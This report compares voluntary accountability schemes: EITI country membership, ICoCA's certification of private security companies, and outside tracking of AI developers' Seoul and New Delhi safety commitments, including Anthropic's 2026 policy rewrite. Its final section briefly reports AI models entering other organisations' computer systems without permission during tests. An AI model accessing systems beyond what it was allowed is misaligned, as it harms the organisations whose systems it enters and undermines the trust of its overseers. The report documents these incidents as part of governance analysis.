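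Campaigners had hoped that development banks would penalize the government for this, because Azerbaijan wanted loans for a pipeline network to carry its gas to Europe. But in October 2017 the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development approved $500 million for one of the pipelines. European governments cared more about having an alternative to Russian gas than about Azerbaijan's EITI membership. The government set up its own commission to publish extractive data and no longer had to answer to an international board about its treatment of NGOs.

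### The United States

The United States left EITI without being suspended. President Obama had announced in 2011 that the country would join, partly to set an example to poorer countries, and EITI admitted it in 2014. The Interior Department published two reports and a good website on revenue from federal land.

Corporate income tax was the main obstacle to the United States meeting the EITI standard. American law prevents the tax authority from publishing a company's return without the company's consent, so EITI reporting depended on companies volunteering the figures, and most of those asked did not. In early 2017 Congress also cancelled a regulation that would have made oil and mining companies publish their payments to governments. That November the Interior Department told EITI that the United States was withdrawing immediately as an implementing country, saying that the standard did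 not fully account for the American legal framework. The United States would remain a "supporting country", which backs the initiative without having to meet the standard at home.

Tax secrecy was a real legal obstacle, but officials had known about it when they applied. Critics attributed the withdrawal to the administration's closeness to the oil industry. The United States left before EITI had validated it, and leaving had little effect on the country. American oil companies did not need EITI membership to borrow money, and the government continued to publish much of its revenue data.

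### When the threat works

Burkina Faso's withdrawal in December 2026 makes Azerbaijan look less like an exception. Burkina Faso had been a member since 2009 and scored 75.5 points in 2023, after two coups in 2022, according to EITI's *Le Burkina Faso obtient un score global modéré* (2023). The Board gave credit for work done before the coups but was seriously concerned about their effects. In a letter to the Board's chair on 3 December announcing the withdrawal, the finance minister complained that EITI had drifted from its task of comparing payments with receipts, and rejected its remarks on civic freedom and the media, according to Ghana MMA's *Burkina Faso quits global mining transparency body* (2026). A new state office will trace mining income and report to the president and prime minister. The government has not said whether companies or civil society groups will have seats on it.

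A threat of suspension is strongest against a government that needs outside lenders, donors or investors who care about EITI membership, and that has no strong reason to silence its critics. It is weak against a government that has gas Europe wants, or gold it can sell at high prices to buyers who don't ask about EITI. Governments of this second kind are often the ones campaigners most want to influence.

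Some countries rejoin after leaving or being delisted. Gabon rejoined in 2021, eight years after its delisting, and Niger rejoined in 2020 after leaving in 2017. Membership evidently has some value to these governments.

EITI has since made its rule on civil society more forgiving. Until June 2025, a country that only partly met the requirement faced suspension. Now a "limited" score brings corrective actions with a deadline, and suspension follows only if the country makes no progress. The Board has also placed Tanzania and Madagascar under "enhanced scrutiny", a milder step than suspension. These intermediate steps may keep a hesitant government talking, but they also give a hostile one more time to restrict its critics while it keeps the EITI label. Azerbaijan had almost two years between its downgrade and its suspension and did little in that time to loosen its controls, so I don't expect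 longer deadlines alone to change such a government's mind.

### What happens to companies

EITI (2023) sets nine expectations for supporting companies, including publicly backing the initiative, publishing a policy on gender diversity and disclosing payments to governments. The secretariat assesses the companies before each members' meeting, roughly every three years, and publishes the results after the companies have reviewed them.

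In the 2023 round the secretariat rated 62 companies on each expectation as "met", "partially met" or "not met". According to EITI, a majority met most of the expectations and almost all had published a statement of support. BHP, Rio Tinto and Anglo American met all nine (Transparency International Australia, 2024). Meeting most of the expectations is a weak result, however, because they differ so much in difficulty. A company can write a statement of support quickly, but publishing its tax payments in every country may upset a host government or help a competitor.

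In 2021, ExxonMobil and Chevron declined to disclose their payments to governments outside EITI, although both had seats on its Board, according to The Star's *Exxon, Chevron conceal payments to some governments* (2021). They were helping to judge countries' transparency while failing to meet a core expectation themselves. In January 2022, Oxfam America wrote to Board members and American-listed companies to ask for real consequences for such failures, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Oxfam America calls on EITI members to support meaningful Company Expectations* (2022). At EITI's 2023 conference, protesters demanded Exxon's removal from the Board.

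The new Board agreed late that year to send a follow-up survey to companies that had fallen short. EITI's rules on suspension and delisting apply only to countries, so a company that doesn't disclose its payments can expect only bad publicity and more questions. A member government that fails to publish its payment data on time faces automatic suspension.

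## Certifying companies and hearing complaints: private security

In private security, unlike in EITI, companies rather than governments face discipline. Companies signed a code and answer to an association that certifies them, hears complaints about them and can expel them. Governments signed a separate text about their own duties, which nobody enforces.

### One text for states, another for companies

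In September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater, working for the US State Department, shot dead 17 civilians in Baghdad. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross had begun talks on private security companies in 2006, and 17 states adopted the Montreux Document in September 2008. According to the Swiss foreign ministry's page *The Montreux Document*, 61 states and three international organisations now support it.

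The first part of the document restates existing international law for the state that hires a security company, the state where the company works and the state where it is based. In Baghdad, the United States was both the hiring state and the home state, and Iraq was the state where Blackwater worked. A government that hires a contractor keeps its own legal duties and may not, for example, put the contractor in command of a prisoner-of-war camp. The second part lists good practices, such as licensing and supervising companies.

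Joining is easy because it creates no new obligations. A government sends Switzerland a short diplomatic note, and DCAF, a Geneva centre on security governance, has published a template for it. Participants have had a forum for informal exchange since 2014, but unlike EITI, the forum does not score its members.

The 17 states only invited companies to adopt the good practices that they "consider appropriate", according to the text quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Montreux document on pertinent international legal obligations and good practices for states*. The industry's own text, the International Code of Conduct, followed in November 2010. Its rules cover a range of subjects, including the use of force, detention, forced labour and human trafficking. According to the Swiss government's *Private security companies*, the code had 58 signatories at its launch and about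 700 by September 2013. That month, governments, companies and civil society groups founded the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) in Geneva to oversee the code.

From then on, companies that wanted to stay in the scheme had to join the association, pay dues and accept monitoring. By 2020 only about 100 companies were committed to the code, according to the Swiss government's *10 years of the International Code of Conduct for Private Security*. Some of the 700 may have closed or merged as work in Iraq and Afghanistan declined. But the size of the drop suggests that many companies were willing to commit to the code only if nobody checked whether they followed it.

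### Joining and getting certified

Company numbers have since recovered, partly because ICoCA created easier ways to join. In April 2026 it had 189 companies, more than half of them certified, and 10 member governments (ICoCA, 2026). Belize and Panama were the latest governments to join (ICoCA, *Shaping Private Security Governance in the Americas*, 2026). ICoCA's annual report (2025) has the most recent full breakdown of companies by level.

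| Level | What the company has to show | Companies on 1 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliate | Commitment to the code; ICoCA makes its own checks, with no outside audit | 70 |
| Transitional member | Policies that ICoCA has reviewed against the code, and a promise to get certified by a set date | 22 |
| Certified member | A certificate from an outside auditor, plus ICoCA's own assessment | 85 |

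Transitional members' deadline for getting certified appears on their certificates. For example, ICoCA gave NEC Security Services, a state-owned company in Uganda, 28 months (ICoCA, 2024). Affiliates have no such deadline, and some remain affiliates because they can't afford an outside audit or because their customers don't ask for one.

A company that wants certification first hires an auditor from a certification body that ICoCA accepts. The auditor checks the company against PSC.1 (an American standard for security work on land), ISO 18788 (an international standard for the same work) or ISO 28007 (which covers armed guards on ships). American experts wrote PSC.1 because the code had called for objective, measurable standards, according to *CIS 10 Certification of the Management Systems of Private Security Companies*, guidance from UKAS, Britain's accreditation service. Auditors look at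 how the company manages its work, such as whether it has rules on force, trains its guards in them and investigates shootings.

The company then applies to ICoCA, which can ask for more information about how the company's work affects human rights. The company must also publicly declare that it intends to follow the code. Certification lasts three years. Under ICoCA's *Articles of Association*, certification confirms that a company's "systems and policies" meet the code's principles and that the company is undergoing monitoring. A company with excellent rules on the use of force can therefore be certified even if one of its guards ignores them.

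Minutes from ICoCA (2026) record that a company in the scheme asked ICoCA to recognise a Chinese national standard, GB/T 42675. The Chinese text overlaps with ISO 18788 by about 95%, but its drafters replaced references to international law, and to bodies such as ICoCA, with Chinese equivalents. ICoCA's compliance committee split five to one on the request, and ICoCA's *Certification* still lists only the three older standards. If ICoCA accepted the Chinese standard, it would have to check companies against the missing 5% itself, which includes most of what connects ISO 18788 to the code.

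### Monitoring

Companies send ICoCA a confidential written assessment of their own performance. The secretariat compares it with news reports and with information from about 60 member civil society groups, and can also visit the companies.

Self-reporting appears to produce very little information. ICoCA's *Registering a Complaint* shows that companies reported five incidents in 2024, two of which involved the use of force. ICoCA had well over a hundred companies at the time, many working in countries such as Iraq and Somalia, so the figure probably depends more on what they chose to report than on how their guards behaved.

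ICoCA can learn more by visiting a site. In April 2024 UN human rights experts wrote about alleged abuses at North Mara, a Tanzanian gold mine run by the Canadian company Barrick, and named the security contractor, which belongs to an ICoCA-certified group. ICoCA staff visited the mine that December and interviewed guards, managers, police, local groups and residents. They found no credible evidence that the contractor had broken the code. They gave the contractor and Barrick a detailed report and published a summary.

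The review had a narrow scope. ICoCA did not investigate the Tanzanian police, the main subject of lawsuits over killings at North Mara, because the code covers only private companies. ICoCA can act on a shooting near the mine only if a private company employed the shooter.

If the secretariat finds a breach, it first advises the company. The Board can then order corrective action by a deadline, and must begin suspension proceedings if the company does not take reasonable steps in time. The Board has the same make-up and voting rule as the Voluntary Principles Initiative's, so every decision needs the support of at least two directors from each group.

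This rule lets a group block a decision by staying away. In April 2026 the Board could not adopt any resolutions because too few industry directors attended. Nothing suggests they stayed away on purpose. A drafter could still prevent the problem by letting the other directors decide disciplinary cases if a group misses two meetings in a row.

### What happens to a complaint

If a guard beats a farmer outside a mine, the farmer or someone acting for him can complain to ICoCA. The complaint must allege specific conduct that would violate the code and say that it harmed the farmer. ICoCA's secretariat then tells him about procedures that might give him a remedy, including the security company's own. If he says the company's procedure is unfair or inaccessible, the secretariat reviews that claim.

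So ICoCA mainly examines how the company handles complaints, and does not hold a trial about the beating. The Board can recommend mediation, another procedure or corrective action, and can suspend or expel a company that refuses to cooperate. It cannot award the farmer compensation. In 2013 campaigners said the scheme would be credible only with a third-party complaints mechanism that could "truly ensure remedy" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Civil Society Statement on the Articles of Association*). ICoCA's procedure falls short of that, since the farmer may still need to go to court.

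ICoCA's figures for complaints conflict. Its annual report gives nine complaints against security companies for 2025, and nine more against other organisations, which ICoCA did not accept. A table on its website gives 14 complaints for 2025 and 57 since the scheme began operating, 23 of them against members. The complaints page gives 48 up to the end of 2024. Nine more would make 57, so the table's total fits the annual report's figure better than the table's own figure of 14.

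The number of expelled companies is also unclear. For 2025, the annual report gives none and the website gives one, while a quarterly update by ICoCA (2025) gives two for July to September alone. The figures may cover different kinds of removal, because ICoCA can also remove a company for not paying its dues. ICoCA (2023) reports that it removed five companies in 2022, one of them for not cooperating in good faith. The published tables do not name the companies or connect any removal to a particular abuse.

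Even 57 complaints would be few for about a decade of work by armed guards in around 100 countries. Many people who live near a guarded site have probably never heard of ICoCA. The code requires companies to publish their complaints procedures on a website, which is little use to people without internet access. In October 2025 the secretariat proposed amending the code to let companies publish them in other ways too.

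Complaint outcomes are mostly private. The Board may publish a statement about a company but doesn't have to, and a 2019 agreement with Switzerland protects the confidentiality of ICoCA's documents. ICoCA argues that this strengthens its independence. But ICoCA, like the Voluntary Principles, could protect witnesses and still publish a short, anonymous account of each closed complaint, with the allegation, the result and the time it took.

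### Why companies accept all this

Companies seek certification mainly because customers ask for it. The secretariat of the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) told its Board in April 2026 that about 90% of demand comes from clients, and that tenders in markets such as Iraq and Somalia increasingly require certification. Swiss embassies write it into their contracts. Every security company on the TotalEnergies-led East African Crude Oil Pipeline has to belong to ICoCA.

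The American and British governments helped start this. In December 2012 Britain chose PSC.1 as the standard for British companies providing security on land in dangerous places abroad. In 2013 the US State Department said it expected to require ICoCA membership from bidders for its next worldwide contract to protect diplomats. These were purchasing policies, which a government can change whenever it writes a new tender, so a company has to check the current tender to see whether a condition still applies.

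Switzerland went further with a law, in force since September 2015, that requires companies providing security abroad from Switzerland to notify the government in advance and take part in the scheme. ICoCA describes this as a duty to be certified, but the rule for companies that leave refers only to membership. Under article 9 of the Swiss *Ordinance of 24 June 2015 on Private Security Services provided Abroad (OPSA)*, a company that withdraws or is expelled must immediately tell the foreign ministry why. If nothing fundamental prevents its return, the ministry tells it to "take the measures required to join again within six months".

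The Swiss law makes it much harder for a company to escape discipline by resigning, as a member of the Voluntary Principles Initiative can. The law is still in use. In 2025 the authorities received 82 declarations from companies, prohibited no activities and filed two criminal complaints, according to the FDFA's *Private security services provided abroad in 2025* (2026). But the law applies only to companies with a link to Switzerland, which make up a small part of the world market.

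Customers do not have to meet the same standards as security companies. A mining or oil company can become an ICoCA observer by submitting a statement of support, and ICoCA has no formal requirement about the company's past conduct. Some Board members were uneasy about a recent applicant, and the secretariat suggested asking future applicants for firmer evidence, such as a reference to ICoCA in their purchasing documents. That condition would be sensible because buyers contribute to the scheme mainly by requiring their suppliers to be members.

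### Companies the scheme does not reach

A code that relies on customers to enforce it has little effect where they don't care about it. The Russian mercenary group Wagner, which fought in Syria, Libya, the Central African Republic and Mali, never joined. The governments that hired it wanted fighters and had no interest in requiring certification. The Russian state financed Wagner and, after the group's leader died in 2023, moved much of its African work to a force under the defence ministry.

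Russia has not joined the Montreux Document either. The document's first part describes law that binds Russia anyway, including a state's responsibility for fighters who act on its instructions, so Russia's absence matters less than it seems. However, there is no body that can enforce this law, and UN talks on a treaty for private military and security companies have not yet created one. State-owned companies can join the scheme, as NEC's membership shows.

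Subcontracting leaves another gap. A certified company can win a contract that requires certification and then pass some of the work to a small local firm outside the scheme. The secretariat has made closer oversight of subcontracting a priority. A buyer could address the problem sooner by applying the same condition to every subcontractor, as the pipeline project does by covering all its security companies.

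ICoCA's money also comes from few sources. In 2024 Britain and Switzerland supplied nearly half of its income of about 1.76 million Swiss francs, and companies' dues 39%. The American contribution fell by almost half that year, to about 108,000 francs, and the annual report does not list the United States among the funders for 2025. ICoCA spent more than it received in 2024, and its reserves fell by more than half. The governments that pay for the scheme are also among its most important customers, so a change in British or Swiss policy could deprive it of both a funder and a customer.

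ICoCA tells its critics that certification is only one part of continuous oversight. It argues that affiliation brings in companies that could not yet pass an audit and gives them time to improve. The secretariat also told the Board that it rarely finds serious problems when companies renew their certification, because it has already been monitoring them. That may be the reason, but weak monitoring would also find few serious problems. Clients now invite ICoCA to visit their sites, as TotalEnergies did in Uganda, and this is better evidence of progress. The secretariat said this would not have happened several years ago. ICoCA has also promised to publish more about monitoring and complaints.

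### What technology pledges could copy

Organisers of an AI pledge could copy the separate text for states. As in private security, governments buy AI systems, host the companies that build them and govern the places where people use them. A document setting out their existing duties in each role would give others a basis for holding them to account, whereas the Seoul commitments assign duties only to companies.

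The three levels of membership would also transfer well, provided that every level below certification has an expiry date. Combining an outside audit with a further check by the association would transfer well too. Auditors already certify companies against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. It has the same weakness as PSC.1, because a developer with well-organised management can still release a dangerous model. The association's check would therefore need to cover the model tests.

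A complaints channel might work better in AI than in private security, because many of the people affected are online and some are engineers who know what their employer promised. It would need to accept complaints from people who have not been harmed, since a skipped safety test may not hurt anyone until much later.

Buyers' influence over security companies is much harder to reproduce with AI developers. A security company that earns 60% of its revenue from embassies can hardly refuse their conditions, but an AI developer that earns 2% from governments can. An embassy in Baghdad can also choose between many certified companies, while a ministry that wants one of the best AI models has only a few suppliers. Contract conditions would have more effect on companies that sell mainly to the state, such as makers of face recognition for police forces or of military software. For general-purpose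 AI, banks, hospitals and other large businesses would also have to ask for certification, as oil companies did in private security.

An association for frontier AI developers would also have very few members. ICoCA can expel one of its 189 companies without much effect on its budget. If six developers split an association's costs equally, expelling one would remove a sixth of its income, so the association would need another source of money before it could credibly threaten expulsion.

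## Tracking by outsiders: the AI summit commitments

AI developers have no equivalent of the private security association. When 16 of them accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments named the companies but did not assign an official body to check whether they kept the commitments. Non-profit groups and academics have taken on that work, mostly by reading what the companies publish.

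### What the companies promised in Seoul

The commitments set out three outcomes in eight numbered paragraphs. Under the first outcome, companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. Each company sets thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose them, and describes how it will keep its models below them. Under the second, companies are accountable for this work, which means assigning people and money to it. Under the third, they are open with outsiders about this work, unless publication would increase the risk or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the public benefit.

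Each company's safety framework was due by the next summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds they have set.

The UK Government text also gives companies ways to limit what they must do. They may change their "approaches" to the three outcomes if they publicly explain the change and their reasons. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company whose best model is a year behind can argue that it has nothing to assess. Companies must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to judge their adherence, so a company could comply by stating that no outsiders are involved.

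The UK Government added four companies to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, bringing the total to 20. These were Magic and Nvidia from the United States and 01.AI and MiniMax from China. Several of China's strongest developers never joined. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek signed a separate Chinese pledge with 13 other companies in December 2024, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The signatories promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. A tracker that covers only the Seoul signatories therefore leaves out some of the companies developing the most advanced models.

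### Who does the checking

At the time of the Seoul summit, Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, and the ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). Six months earlier, at the first summit in the series, four developers had agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. Politico reported that three of them had not done so by late April 2024.

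Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, was more hopeful. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), he expected the commitments to help the public judge whether each company was doing enough. That depended on people reading the companies' safety policies, but *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post from May 2024, warned that people paid almost no attention to what the existing policies said or whether companies followed them.

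METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps the best-known list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The list sorts the signatories by whether they have published a framework. METR says that listing a document does not mean endorsing it. METR is not wholly detached, since it proposed such policies in 2023 and offers to help companies write them.

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that noticed Anthropic's edits to its website, applied a stricter test in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which graded the 16 original signatories on how fully they had met the promise by 10 February 2025. Ten had not publicly met every part of it (The Midas Project, 2025). Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The ten included Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, although METR counted both as having published. xAI's document was still a draft, which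 the company finished only in August 2025, more than three months after its own deadline.

### The twenty signatories at the end of 2026

METR's *Common Elements* (2025) listed twelve companies with frameworks in March 2025. METR's list had the same twelve in December 2025, and GovAI researchers also counted twelve in March 2026. The table gives the latest evidence for each company as of early December 2026.

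| Company | Published document | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, listed in November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Updated by July 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Updated by July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Updated by July 2026 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Updated by July 2026 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Listed in December 2025 |
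| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Listed in December 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Listed in December 2025 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Listed in December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Listed in December 2025 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Listed in December 2025 |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Listed in December 2025 |
| IBM | A summary of its existing AI governance | No framework for severe risks by December 2025 |
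| Samsung | A safety framework for AI that runs on devices | No framework for severe risks by December 2025 |
| 01.AI | None | Missing in December 2025 |
| Inflection AI | None | Missing in December 2025 |
| MiniMax | None | Missing in December 2025 |
| Mistral AI | None | Missing in December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | Missing in December 2025 |
| Zhipu AI | None | Missing in December 2025 |

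Some of the six missing frameworks are more worrying than others. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff two months before the Seoul summit, and Inflection no longer competes at the frontier. The missing frameworks from Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu matter more because these companies release capable models that anyone can download and that cannot be recalled afterwards. All six companies might now argue that they have no frontier model, but the text they signed set a fixed date for every signatory to produce a framework.

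### What the frameworks contain

Publishing a framework fulfils only the easiest of the Seoul promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checked the twelve published frameworks for nine features, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities and protection against theft of the model. Nine frameworks set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI set both, while Cohere's sets neither. At the end of 2025, therefore, only six of the 20 signatories had a published policy that covered both parts of the promise not to "develop or deploy".

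METR recorded whether each feature was present, while researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded how much each company had committed itself to. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the twelve documents on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a quotation and the reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company can see what to dispute.

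Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. None scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because their thresholds often rest on words nobody can measure, such as "severe". Seven scored zero on internal audit. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" steps as serious as pausing development, without making clear who would decide.

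The scores use demanding criteria, based on a risk management scheme that SaferAI's own researchers had proposed. The Seoul commitments did not include most of what these criteria measure, so the median score of 18% does not show how much of its promise a typical company kept. It is fairer to compare companies with what others have already agreed to do. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest on governance, where copying the best practice would earn 75% and the median company scored 20%, although steps such as naming an executive responsible for risk require no scientific breakthrough.

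By July 2026, five of the companies had published fuller versions of their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that the frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear decision-maker. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also noted that American and European legal deadlines were approaching. New laws may therefore have prompted the improvements more than the 2024 pledge did.

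### Releases without the promised documents

Outsiders need test results to check whether a company followed its framework for a particular model, and companies have sometimes published these results late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and the company replied that it was meeting them. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety document the following month.

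Neither case is a clear breach. The signatories promised "public transparency" about how they carry out the commitments, but the text sets no deadline tied to a model's release. Google could cite that wording in its defence, but the parliamentarians had the stronger argument about the commitments' purpose, since test results are most useful before millions of people start using a model.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying that the model was not a frontier model. That may well have been true, but OpenAI made that judgment itself.

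Companies can also rewrite a framework before it restricts them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk against their competitors in some way, which could lower standards across the industry without any company appearing to move first. They also found that some revisions weakened earlier commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders struggle to tell a reasonable correction from a weakened commitment without a log of changes.

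### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023 and presented it as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. The most disputed change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, governments had moved more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, one company could not achieve some of the later safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had described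 its own highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

These reasons rest on a worry about competitors. Anthropic argued that if it stopped and others did not, less careful developers would take the lead. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, reports the company's further argument that the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

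Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Existing protections stay in place, but protection against theft by state hackers is now only a recommendation. The new version also introduced a list of safety goals, which Anthropic calls non-binding, and regular risk reports, which cover some models the company uses only internally.

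Many outsiders regarded the change as a broken promise, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some concluded that safety commitments from AI companies were worthless. Defenders could point to a footnote, present since the policy's second version, that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. The promise had therefore always been conditional, but few people seem to have understood it that way. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for how easy it had been to think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him exactly that more than a dozen times.

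Williams and Freund viewed the change negatively at first, then more positively. They think it is better to admit a constraint than to retain a promise the company won't follow, and they value the reports. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything in return. They also point out that Anthropic largely assesses its own work. An outside expert has to review a report only if the model is extremely capable and the company has cut significant material from the public version.

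Whether Anthropic also broke its Seoul commitment depends on how one reads the clause about changing approaches. Read literally, the clause covers everything in the eight numbered paragraphs, including the promise not to develop or deploy, and Anthropic did explain its reasons in public. On that reading, a signatory can abandon the most important promise in the text by publicly explaining why, which the drafters almost certainly did not intend. A better clause would have let companies change their methods but not the promise itself.

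Anthropic's main reason also raises doubts about whether the pledge worked. Sixteen companies made the same promise in Seoul on the same day, which should have reduced each one's fear of stopping alone, but less than two years later Anthropic evidently did not expect its rivals to stop.

In November 2026 the company slowed down anyway. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei announced the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model follows its developers' intentions). He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay might continue after January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in general releases. The difference matters for monitoring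 because outsiders can see when a model goes on sale but not when its training starts. Because the delay is voluntary, the company decides how long it lasts, and outsiders have no threshold to compare with the decision, as they would have had under the old policy.

### New Delhi changes the subject

The Seoul deadline fell at the Paris summit. Wilhelm (2025) notes in *AI Policy Corner* that speakers there emphasised the benefits of AI over its risks, which left the future of the Seoul commitments in doubt. The focus on benefits was stronger still at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, which produced its own pledge for companies, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments.

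The Asia Group names 11 signatories, seven of which had also signed in Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other four, BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket, are Indian.

The promise to measure real-world use requires the companies to publish statistics, with personal details removed, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and skills. The promise on languages and cultures includes developing tests for languages that existing ones neglect, as Kumar (2026) reports in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*

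The usage statistics are due by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027, so nobody has missed the deadline yet. Some signatories can keep this promise by continuing what they already do. Anthropic has published regular reports on the use of its Claude models since February 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use that September.

The language promise is harder to assess because it has no comparable target. At the time of the summit, Anthropic announced work with three Indian organisations on locally relevant tests. Microsoft has helped to build a set of health tests with Indian community health workers, according to Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*. They explain that translation alone isn't enough because a health test written for Western patients may contain little about tuberculosis, which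 is far more common in India. They welcome the commitment as a first step but want independent testers and regular publication of the results, neither of which it guarantees.

Signatories are supposed to report through the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme in which companies describe how they manage AI risks. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) announced in March that a revised questionnaire was coming. No outside group appears to run a company-by-company tracker for the New Delhi commitments like the ones for Seoul.

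The new pledge did not cancel the Seoul pledge, and the companies that signed in Seoul are still bound as much as they ever were. But the New Delhi summit offered no official occasion to ask about missing frameworks. Mistral's chief executive gave a keynote speech there a year after his company's framework was due. In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Nolan (2026) reports a complaint from Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute that people had discussed risks such as loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this discussion reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was glad that there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

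Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) explains the change sympathetically. Much of the world fears exclusion from AI more than it fears the technology, and a summit hosted by India was bound to reflect that. This is a good reason to add commitments on languages and jobs, but it doesn't explain why no host has reviewed the earlier ones. Because the subject changes with every host, the summit series needs a permanent office, or at least a standing agenda item, to follow up on companies' earlier promises.

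### How far outside tracking can go

Outside tracking costs much less than EITI's validations or ICoCA's site visits. Six researchers produced the SaferAI grades from public documents. Trackers also don't need the companies' permission to publish, whereas the Christchurch Call's advisers backed down when members objected to their reports.

Outside trackers can assess only what companies disclose, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a written commitment may not reflect what a company does. Relying on disclosure also makes scrutiny uneven. Anthropic received the highest mark from both the Midas Project and SaferAI, but it has also attracted some of the fiercest criticism, partly because it publishes enough for critics to compare successive versions of its policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. The Technology Innovation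 Institute never published a framework, so critics have no revisions to check for weakened commitments.

Access to the companies' internal work would help outsiders track the commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that the company has begun working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders who get access similar to an employee's. They could check, for example, whether a company really delayed training. But as long as the arrangement is voluntary, the company can end it.

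Trackers can penalize companies only through publicity. This may have encouraged xAI to finish its draft, but it produced no additional frameworks between March 2025 and March 2026, although METR's website named the companies without one. Bad publicity works best on companies whose customers, staff or investors follow AI safety, and a developer in Abu Dhabi or Beijing may have few such customers, staff or investors.

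The governments that announced the Seoul commitments could have strengthened the tracking with little effort. An official could have written to each company without a framework, asked when it would publish one, and posted the letter and any reply beside the company's name on the government's list of signatories.

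## Follow-up led by a government: the White House accord of 2026

After the Seoul summit, outsiders did most of the work of identifying which companies had missed the deadline. The White House has taken on that job for its own Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Nine weeks after six companies signed the accord, officials met them and agreed dates for their main promises. None of those dates had passed by 6 December 2026, so the follow-up can be judged on its design but not yet on its results.

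### From a state dinner to a signing

In the months before the accord, several developers admitted that their AI systems had accessed computers they were not supposed to. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Some executives, most prominently Anthropic's Dario Amodei, called for slower development.

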